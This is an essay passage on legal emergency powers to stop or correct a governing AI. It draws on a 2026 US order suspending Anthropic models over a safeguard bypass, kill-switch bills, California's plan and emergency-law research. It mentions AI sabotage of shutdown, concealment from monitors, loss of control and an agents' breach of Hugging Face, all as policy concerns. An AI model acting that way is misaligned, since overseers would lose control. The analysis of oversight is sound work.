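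On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). According to the headline of an Axios report the next day, the company had ninety minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. It did not publish the directive, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear,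 and grounded in technical facts".

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and it redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

This was a fast order on contested evidence, and nothing published so far shows that it was a pretext. Both sides agreed that the bypass existed but disagreed about how dangerous it was, and Anthropic built a defence against it. The order may have been a sensible precaution, an honest false alarm or an exaggeration, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the finding.

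Within days of the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein responded in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes him as arguing that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard.

His point supports half of the argument from necessity. Officials who believed they faced an emergency used a law made for something else, and an order about foreigners ended up shutting out Americans too. But they did not need a new law to act fast, since the models were unavailable the same day. A dedicated law could have added a stated reason, a published standard of evidence and a route to an independent judge.

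### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a dedicated law. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would instead give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

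The bill targets commercial systems. It applies to a company if its AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would almost certainly not cover a government that ran its own governing AI, so treating the bill as a model for such a system is an inference.

Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within fifteen days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that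 Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would carry out the order.

Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
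- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

On a literal reading, a faction could cause several of these without any fault in the AI. The definition of sabotage does not require the AI to be the saboteur, so an employee who secretly cut the shutdown channel would create a covered incident. The false hospital readings described earlier could create another if ten people died, since the developer would not have intended the system to cut the power. An allegation that the system has a hidden goal requires no deaths or damage and would be very hard to disprove in an evening.

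The same definitions could miss real emergencies. The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning of an imminent one would not be enough. It is doubtful that the June bypass would have qualified. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. Yet Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both episodes.

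### Where a manufactured incident would be caught

Suppose a Secretary of Homeland Security wants an AI system switched off and has a forged log that shows the system hiding its actions. The two officials the Secretary must consult might notice the forgery. They could object, resign or talk to the press, but they could not veto the order, and the same president appointed all three.

The company would be the next to find out, and it would probably be best placed to expose the fraud because it would have the genuine logs. The bill helps by requiring it to preserve those logs and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. But the company would have to obey the order first. It would then have 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and the request would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused,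 so a Secretary who had invented the incident could ignore it.

A company certain of its case might refuse to comply. It could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, where it could show its logs. But the Secretary's own department would decide whether the company had broken the law.

The bill also requires the department to audit the company after it complies. The audit is meant to check whether the company followed the order, so an inspector could complete it properly without asking whether the incident was real. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline and does not require the report to include the supporting evidence. Journalists would have trouble getting that evidence from the department because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information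 laws.

The first independent body that could overturn the order would be the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The company would have sixty days to petition it, and the bill doesn't make the company wait for the Secretary's reply. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, so a forged log might be exposed within days if the judges were willing to examine it at once. But they might not be, since the bill gives them no deadline and American judges often defer to the executive on national security. The ruling on Papen's takeover of Prussia took three months and came too late to matter.

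So a manufactured incident would most likely come to light in court, after the shutdown, and only if the company sued. A commercial developer would have good reason to sue because it would be losing money every day. With a governing AI, this incentive could disappear, because the bill lets only the company subject to the order petition the court, and the equivalent for a governing AI might be the office that runs it. In the earlier example, a constitution that copied this rule would leave the decision to sue with the grid office, the minister's accomplice. It would be safer to let the state auditor, opposition legislators or affected citizens sue as well.

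The bill also sets no expiry date for the order, which would stay in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. This does not meet Rossiter's conditions for how emergency powers should end. Nor does the bill meet his condition for how they should begin, because the Secretary both declares the emergency and orders the correction. Perez proposes rules for emergency orders that would fix some of this. Each order would state its reasons, set conditions for resuming operation, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Those affected would also get prompt review.

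Every action listed in the bill stops or restricts a system, which would limit what a faction could gain from a forged log. But an order "may include" those actions, and the wording does not clearly exclude others. A Secretary could try to argue that a proportionate response includes changing how the system behaves.

### Rival bills and California's proposal

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies, rather than the government, decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because an open-ended mandate might reach search engines and medical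 software. Paul proposed a committee to study the matter, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

Kennedy's approach would stop an official from inventing an incident to shut down a rival's system. It would also leave the public dependent on companies that may not want to switch off a profitable product. For a governing AI, the equivalent would be to trust its operator, which could be the faction.

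Two other bills would try to prevent the emergency by pausing development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes H.R. 10538 and its Senate counterpart, S. 5493, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. They would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Nobody could trigger a general pause by staging an incident, because it doesn't require anyone to declare that a particular system has failed, but it would do nothing about a system already governing.

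In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down fully. He returned to the idea in an executive order of 18 September 2026, which asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), these were to cover a kill switch, outside evaluators and wider incident reporting. The order did not itself require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

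Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom released the results on 18 November with the advice of four outside experts. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the imminent danger passed. The power is a last resort, which CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes as applying when companies refuse to contain their own systems.

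The California plan would probably catch a manufactured emergency sooner than H.R. 9917 would. It would require compelling evidence, whereas the federal bill requires only the Secretary's determination. Licensed auditors would have access to the models and would have to send the state their unredacted findings, so people outside the government would also have evidence. The state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate every shutdown order, but only after the shutdown, and the governor appoints the head of that office. The plan also allows action before any harm has occurred, which reduces the risk of missing an emergency but makes false alarms more likely.

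None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when his party will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what form the party's work on AI will take.

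California may move first. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December, and *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could interfere. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new third-party audit and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers, which are the parts of California's plan most useful against a staged emergency. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws.

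### What existing law provides

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine. What can people interrupt, and at what point? Who has the authority to interrupt it? What evidence justifies interrupting it? And whose knowledge counts when people decide on a stop or contest one?

Giving people a fast power does not guarantee that they will use it, even when it is clear who may use it and when. Anyone may press the red stop button on an escalator, and the danger is usually obvious. Yet in February 2026, a man caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station lay there for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the button without pressing it, and he died ten days later.

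With a governing AI, the question about knowledge matters most for a manufactured emergency. If the law considers only what the declarer claims to know, forged readings will go unchallenged. Perez found that almost all AI rules rely on information from the companies they regulate, and that AI has no equivalent of the institutions that check such information in aviation and rail.

His survey covered forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping an AI system, and only three of those applied while the system was running. The European Union's AI Act gives the power to stop a system to the organisations that use it and the people who oversee it for them, but not to any public authority. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency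 shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient of the order has good cause to refuse. Vietnam lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

The total of forty makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is, because it includes thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Seven of the other twenty-seven do, which is still few. Perez also found that none of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when a system may resume.

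He also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reports of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. This may exaggerate the problem, since a database of harms will tend to leave out systems that someone stopped in time. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical ability for physical harms and AI agents. A governing AI that rationed electricity could do both kinds of harm, so its constitution would need to provide both the legal authority and the technical ability to stop it.

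### Objections to the kill-switch bills

Critics of the American bills ask many of the same questions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 does specify who decides and which kinds of incident count, but it sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination.

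Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the power would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal with a cyber intrusion quickly. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and he points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The worries about competition have little bearing on a governing AI, because a state would not be selling it against foreign rivals. His doubt about speed is more serious, because an emergency power used too late would carry the risk of abuse without preventing the harm.

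When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, they made a case for it that answers some of this. Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue ones. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would also help a company stop its own system, even if the government moved slowly. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down such systems. The poll shows support for the capability, but those voters may not want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

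Thierer mainly fears abuse. He thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency, and he regards a government kill switch over any communications technology as extraordinarily dangerous. The sponsors address this mostly through the bill's design, which calls for proportionate orders and starts with milder measures such as slowing a system down. Those limits would restrain an honest Secretary who overreacted, but they would do less against a dishonest one, who could forge a more serious incident to justify a more serious order. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because critics feared for free speech. That power never came into force, so there is no record of how often officials would have misused it.

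## The case against any emergency power

Thierer doubts that officials would use a kill switch mainly to stop emergencies. Someone who shares that doubt may conclude that better drafting is not enough and that a governing AI's constitution should contain no emergency procedure. Every correction would then go through the ordinary procedure, and the energy minister in the earlier example would gain nothing by staging a blackout. Judges and scholars developed the arguments for this position with presidents and armies in mind, so applying them to a governing AI is an inference.

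### Jackson and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to go on strike. President Harry Truman believed a strike would endanger the country's defence, so he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the steel mills and run them. No particular statute allowed this, so Truman relied on the general powers the Constitution gives the president. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952), that he had exceeded them.

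Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority and, in a separate opinion, answered the government's argument that a president must have some inherent power to deal with a crisis. He said the men who wrote the Constitution knew about emergencies and knew how convenient an excuse they are for seizing power. They allowed one exception, which lets the government hold prisoners without a judge's review during a rebellion or invasion. He guessed that they left out anything broader because they suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

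The remark could mean that leaders who hold an emergency power may declare emergencies over events they would otherwise have handled normally, or that they may start or invent crises so they can use it. Either habit would put a governing AI at risk, since a faction needs only a declared emergency to use the power.

Jackson compared Germany under Article 48 with France and Britain. In a passage that the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reprinted in 2019, he called the foreign evidence inconclusive on whether governments should have emergency powers at all. It did suggest to him that a free country can live with such powers only if someone other than the executive who uses them controls them. His opinion therefore supports having someone other than the executive declare emergencies more than it supports having no emergency power.

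Truman also had a slower option under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which let him ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for eighty days. He did not use it, partly because the union had already voluntarily delayed its strike for longer than that. After the ruling, the steelworkers were on strike for about seven weeks. The strike was expensive, but it did not cripple the war effort, as Truman had feared it would.

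### Constitutions without an emergency clause

After the American Civil War, the US Supreme Court had taken a harder line than Jackson's. In 1864 the Union army arrested Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring against the government. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Court ruled that a military commission could not try a civilian like him in a state that was neither invaded nor in rebellion and whose ordinary courts were open. Congress could not authorise such a trial either. Justice David Davis, who wrote the opinion, rejected the idea that a government may suspend parts of its constitution in a crisis. He argued that the Constitution already gives the government every power it needs to survive, so the argument from necessity is false. Machiavelli, by contrast, had thought that a republic with only slow institutions must break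 its laws or perish.

All nine justices agreed that the trial was illegal, but the historian KC Johnson points out that four of them gave fundamentally different reasons. They thought Congress could have authorised it. The ruling also came after the war had ended, which the educational site Teaching American History takes as a tacit admission of how hard it is to limit an executive during an emergency.

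American law contains emergency powers even though the Constitution has no general emergency clause. Congress has passed well over a hundred provisions that give the president extra powers once he declares a national emergency. In February 2019 Donald Trump used some of them to pay for a border wall after Congress refused most of the money.

Japan left emergency powers out more deliberately. Its 1889 constitution let the emperor issue emergency ordinances with the force of law while the parliament, the Diet, was not sitting, and in practice the cabinet wrote them. In 1928 the Diet failed to pass a bill that would have extended the death penalty to leaders of movements against the imperial system. The cabinet waited until the session ended and enacted the bill as an emergency ordinance, which the Diet approved the following year. The 1947 constitution does not provide for a state of emergency.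 The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, attributes the omission to Japan's experience with the abuse of such powers.

Even so, the 1947 constitution provides for one kind of crisis. If an emergency comes while the lower house is dissolved, Article 54 lets the cabinet call the upper house into session. The upper house's decisions lapse unless the next lower house agrees to them within ten days of opening. Under Weimar's constitution, the president had been free to rule by decree while the lower house was dissolved. Japan has also passed emergency statutes for natural disasters, nuclear accidents and epidemics, and its prime minister declared a state of emergency under the epidemic statute in April 2020.

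A country that wanted no emergency procedure for its governing AI would have to forbid the legislature to create one, because a frightened legislature could otherwise add it after the first blackout. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy warns that a state relying on its ordinary powers in a crisis may still be abusing them.

### Breaking the law openly

If a real emergency comes and the law offers no way to meet it, somebody will be tempted to break the law. In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) argues that breaking the law can be better than writing an exception into it beforehand. Under his model, officials who believe that obeying the law would lead to disaster may disobey it, but they must openly admit what they did and explain why. The public, usually through legislators, prosecutors or juries, then decides whether to punish the officials or ratify the act, for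 example by passing a law that protects them from being sued. Until the public decides, the act is unlawful and the officials do not know whether they will be punished.

Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. While Congress was not in session, he let the army hold prisoners without a judge's review. He told Congress in July what he had done, and in 1863 he got a statute that authorised the practice and protected the officers involved. The example is imperfect because Lincoln also argued that he had not broken the law.

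Gross prefers open illegality because emergency rules spread into ordinary law. In *Misguided Response* he criticises what he calls the assumption of separation, the belief that a government can keep its measures against terrorism apart from its ordinary law. This belief makes people readier to accept harsh measures, which then spread. If every emergency act has to be lawful, lawyers will stretch the law to permit it, and the stretched law will outlast the crisis. Jackson raised a similar worry in 1944, when he dissented from the Supreme Court's approval of the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He wrote that a principle that a court approves in an emergency "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to pick up.

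The obvious objection to Gross's proposal is that it invites lawlessness. Officials will break the law more readily if they know that the public may forgive them, and a frightened public may forgive nearly anything. Gross replies that uncertainty about ratification deters them. An official who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of ten years in prison has to believe that the emergency justifies that risk. But the most dangerous officials have the least reason to fear punishment, because they expect to control whoever will judge them. In Japan, for instance, the government that issued the ordinance of 1928 was still in office when the Diet ratified it.

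Gross did not write about a governing AI, and his model seems to suit one badly because it assumes that officials can break the law. A governing AI that accepts only authorised corrections would refuse an unlawful one, even if the engineers were willing to go to prison for making it. The designers could leave a technical way round the refusal, but a faction could also use it, without intending to admit it afterwards. If officials rewrote the system and the legislature then relied on it for evidence, ratification would mean little. The legislature could still judge an official who only cut the system's power.

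### Why a crisis would rarely justify a correction

The case against emergency powers to correct a governing AI starts from a difference in purpose. Ebert sent troops into Saxony, and Cuno issued decrees against inflation, because ordinary law did not give them the tools they wanted for dealing with a crisis. Emergency correction would instead change the system that was already handling the crisis, while the crisis was under way.

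An emergency correction makes sense only if changing the governing AI quickly would reduce the harm. Changing a competent AI during a blackout would not reduce the harm, so a crisis such as a blackout can justify an emergency correction only if the AI itself is failing.

Most of the familiar pretexts would then no longer justify using the power. A burning parliament, a forged Communist plan, an ambush on a minister's car or a provoked clash with a neighbouring country would not show whether the system works, and neither would the real storm that the energy minister exploited. A faction would have to fake a failure of the governing AI, as with the false hospital readings. This seems harder to arrange than a blackout, and an investigator would have a specific question to answer, namely whether the system did what its rules required given what it was told.

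The argument depends heavily on the word "competent". A system that has dealt well with ordinary shortages may do badly in one unlike any before, so a crisis is some evidence of failure, but often weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system is failing on one day in a thousand, and that blackouts occur on half of the days when it is failing and on 1 per cent of the days when it is working. The chance that the system is failing on a day with a blackout is then (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01), or just under 5 per cent. The blackout makes a failure almost fifty times as likely, but the system is still probably working. Staged blackouts would weaken the evidence further.

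A crisis can also change what people want. In an epidemic, the legislature may decide that vaccine factories should have electricity before homes do, and it cannot wait ninety days for the change. The system would be following its existing priorities, so it would not be failing. Defenders of the argument could say that the legislature should settle its priorities for shortages in advance. They could also let the legislature choose quickly among options fixed beforehand, without changing the system's goals. The second answer accepts a kind of fast procedure, and a faction would look for ways to use it.

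The argument has a deeper difficulty because it depends on the governing AI having enough authority to handle any crisis, just as Davis's argument depended on the American government having enough power within the Constitution. Giving the AI more authority leaves fewer crises that can justify correcting it, but increases the damage it will do if it fails.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a narrow trigger for an emergency procedure. To justify having no procedure at all, its defenders must also claim that fast failures would do less harm than the abuse of a procedure for stopping them. There is data on how often such abuse happens, at least in human governments.

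### How governments use their emergency clauses

Most of this data comes from two economists, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. "The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions", a chapter of their book *State of Emergency*, compares 351 past and present constitutions on thirty-one features and sorts them into six families. About 90 per cent of countries now have an emergency clause in their constitution. Only seventeen countries have ever dropped one, and only Austria has done so without adopting another.

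The clauses have given more power to one person while adding some checks. The head of state could declare an emergency in 59 per cent of countries with a clause in 1950, and in 81 per cent by 2017. Over the same period, the share of clauses that required someone else's approval rose from 44 to 56 per cent. The lists of permitted reasons for declaring an emergency also grew longer.

*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) gives mixed support to Jackson's suspicion. It found that at least 137 countries were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. Governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when their constitutions make declaring one easy. Since the constitution doesn't cause the disasters, this fits the milder reading of "kindle", in which leaders declare emergencies over events they could have handled otherwise. But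 easier rules did not lead to more declarations over political turmoil, where most suspect emergencies arise.

The same paper reports that countries without an emergency clause declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with one. This comparison comes from descriptive statistics, which do not account for other differences between the two groups, such as poverty or war, and the summary of the 2024 version of *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* leaves it out. It still counts directly against abolition, because it casts doubt on the expectation that removing the clause would remove the emergencies.

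Governments also ignore the emergency clauses they have. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies followed political turmoil more often than natural disasters. In a smaller set of 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that during the pandemic, by contrast, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. More permissive clauses again went with a higher risk, but so did a better rule of law, so the association alone is not a reason to remove the clauses.

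These results support strict clauses over permissive ones. They provide less evidence about having no clause, because without one, any use of emergency powers that lacked another legal basis would count as unlawful.

### Do emergency powers save lives?

A fast emergency power might be worth some abuse if it helped governments deal with disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this in *Emergencies*. Their main sample covers 1,511 country-years, from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in which a natural disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. They gave each constitution two scores from 0 to 1, one for how easily the government could declare an emergency and one for the powers it gained by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. They then compared death tolls, controlling for the number of people affected, population,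 income, type of government, region and year.

More people died where the clause granted more power. The coefficient was 0.807 on the logarithm of deaths, with a standard error of 0.296. A country whose clause scored one standard deviation higher on powers had about 16 per cent more deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 29 per cent. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. How easily the government could declare an emergency made no significant difference overall.

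Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret this as a causal effect. They suggest that governments use a disaster as a pretext for other aims, and they checked that disaster-prone countries had not simply adopted stronger clauses. But constitutions seldom change, so the result comes mostly from comparing different countries. The model explains 79 per cent of the variation in deaths between countries and only 4 per cent of the variation within them. Countries that let their rulers suspend rights may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt builders, in ways that income and region do not capture. A stronger reason for doubt is that the association was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, they should be concentrated in the years when governments had those powers. The estimates for those years were imprecise, so the powers could still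 have an effect, but a strong clause may partly be a sign of bad government.

The two economists do not recommend abolition either, but they would limit the powers a government gains, above all the power to suspend rights. In *Contracting for Catastrophe* (2021), Voigt asks whether citizens could reasonably agree to an emergency clause at all. He suggests that such a clause might protect them from their own urge to act drastically after a disaster, and that measures passed as ordinary statutes tend to become permanent.

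### Do emergencies damage democracy?

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They measured democratic decline with the Varieties of Democracy dataset, in which thousands of experts rate countries' institutions. The first version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75 per cent. These are relative increases, so if a democracy had a 4 per cent chance of starting to decline in a normal year, a 75 per cent increase would make it 7 per cent. Both versions covered the same countries and years, which suggests that the size of the effect depends on the design of the analysis.

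A leader who intends to dismantle a democracy will declare emergencies along the way, so part of the association probably reflects the leader rather than the power. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this when they compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but can also make the patient worse. The crisis that prompted the declaration may also do damage. And since a state of emergency usually suspends some rights, experts may rate a country lower because of the emergency itself, even if the rights are later restored.

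Natural disasters help separate these explanations, because no leader can choose when an earthquake happens. If emergency powers were harmful in themselves, democracy should also decline after emergencies declared over disasters. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found that democratic institutions got worse after emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change after those over terrorism, and improved on almost every measure after those over natural disasters. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, similarly found decline after man-made emergencies but not natural ones.

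However, *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, a study from IGCC, a University of California research institute, finds that repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times as likely. It attributes this mainly to emergency measures that governments find hard to reverse. The study covers repeated disasters, whereas the other two cover declarations, so the findings may not conflict. On balance, the evidence still seems to favor the view that political emergencies are dangerous mostly because of who declares them and why.

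Leaders can also weaken a democracy without a formal emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might weaken democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government has used formal emergency powers in opposition-run states, but has also issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

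These studies give some reason to distrust emergencies that politicians declare over political events, but they cannot show whether a country's governing AI would be safer with no emergency procedure. None of them compares countries that have emergency powers with otherwise similar countries that have none. Hardly any country has none, because most of those without an emergency clause in their constitution have emergency statutes. The studies also concern powers that governments use over citizens, while emergency correction is a power over the government.

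### A fast failure with no lawful remedy

Suppose a country is persuaded anyway, and then the faulty rule described earlier cuts power to its hospitals. Nobody may lawfully correct the governing AI until the ordinary procedure ends, long after the generators have run out of fuel. This is the most serious objection to having no emergency procedure. Davis could count on courts, police and officials to keep working in a crisis, but a failing governing AI would still be in charge of the response. His reasoning therefore does not hold in the only kind of emergency that could justify a correction.

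Defenders of the position can reply that the country needs a response to such failures but does not need anyone to declare them. Its constitution could set automatic limits in advance. For example, if any hospital on a list lost supply for ten minutes, the distribution of electricity would switch from the governing AI to a fixed rota. No official would have discretion, so nobody could be bribed or deceived into declaring an emergency. A faction that tampered with the hospital meters would trigger the rota but could not install a new bidding rule. American stock exchanges already work this way. They halt trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, as it did four times in March 2020, without anyone having to decide whether the panic is justified.

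An automatic limit can detect a harm without identifying its cause, so it would catch even unforeseen failures if they caused a listed harm. Slow failures could wait for the ordinary procedure. But this position has no lawful remedy for fast failures that cause unlisted harms. How much that matters depends on how complete the list is, and Hamilton's point that nobody can predict every danger applies to the people who write it.

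Automatic limits can also cause the trouble they are meant to contain. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market on its first day in force and again three days later. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended the rule that week. Jackson had worried that emergency powers would tempt rulers, but this rule gave nobody any discretion and still seems to have made a crisis worse.

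Somebody must also decide when the governing AI may resume. If an official can make that decision quickly, he still has a fast power over the system. If the decision has to go through the ordinary procedure, the country may have to ration electricity by a crude rota for three months. A faction that only wanted the governing AI suspended for that long could then achieve this by tampering with a few meters.

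## The case for an emergency power that can only stop the system

A stop-only emergency power would let the corrector pause a governing AI, restrict it or restore an earlier version. Giving the system new goals or new controllers would still require the ordinary procedure. A faction that faked an emergency by tampering with a few meters might therefore get the system suspended, but it could not make the system award anyone a contract.

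Under such a rule, the energy minister in the earlier example could have declared his emergency, and the grid office could have paused contract awards that evening. It could not have installed the new bidding rule or cut off the state auditor. Those changes would still have needed the vote the minister expected to lose.

An emergency action should not give the corrector anything lasting that the ordinary procedure would deny. This principle rules out some actions that look like simple stops. A pause with no end date amounts to abolishing the system. A shutdown that erases the system's logs permanently destroys evidence, and a twenty-year contract that the minister signs while the system is off will remain in force after the pause ends.

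A stop-only power reduces what a faction can gain from a false emergency, even if nobody detects the fraud. In the earlier invented example, a fast procedure prevented 89 units of harm a decade, but even a small added risk of capture outweighed that benefit. If each false emergency led only to a pause that did 20 units of harm, four staged emergencies a decade would do 80 units, and the procedure would still be worth having. This assumes that a pause cannot lead to a capture, and the main objection to a stop-only power is that it can.

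Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, draws a related distinction. Claude may decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, even when the people entitled to direct it ask. But it should not use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate person from pausing it. The parallel is partial, because Anthropic also asks Claude not to sabotage other kinds of correction, whereas a governing AI under a stop-only rule would reject a rewrite that had skipped the ordinary procedure.

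### How the possible actions compare

The table lists six emergency actions in rough order of their value to a usurper. The times are estimates for a system whose designers built the controls in advance.

| Action | Speed | Reversibility | Value to a usurper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle the system, by limiting how many decisions it makes or how large they are | Minutes | Immediate | Low, since it only causes delay |
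| Disable one capability, such as awarding contracts | Minutes | Immediate | Usually low, but high if the capability is reporting to the auditor |
| Caretaker mode, in which essential services continue and the system makes no new policy | Minutes to hours | Easy, apart from a backlog of decisions | Moderate, since it freezes policy |
| Restore an earlier version | Hours, with testing | Easy if someone keeps the newer version | Moderate to high, depending on who picks the version |
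| Full shutdown | Minutes to order, perhaps days to do safely | The system can restart, but some of the harm may be permanent | High where the country depends on the system |
| Retrain the system | Days to months | Hard, since the new system may refuse to change back | Highest, since it can give lasting control |

Retraining is the hardest action to justify including in the emergency procedure. Engineers who discover a fault will seldom have a tested replacement within hours, but a faction that planned the emergency can have one ready. A fast power to retrain would therefore mostly help people who knew the emergency was coming. H.R. 9917 does not list retraining among the actions an order may include.

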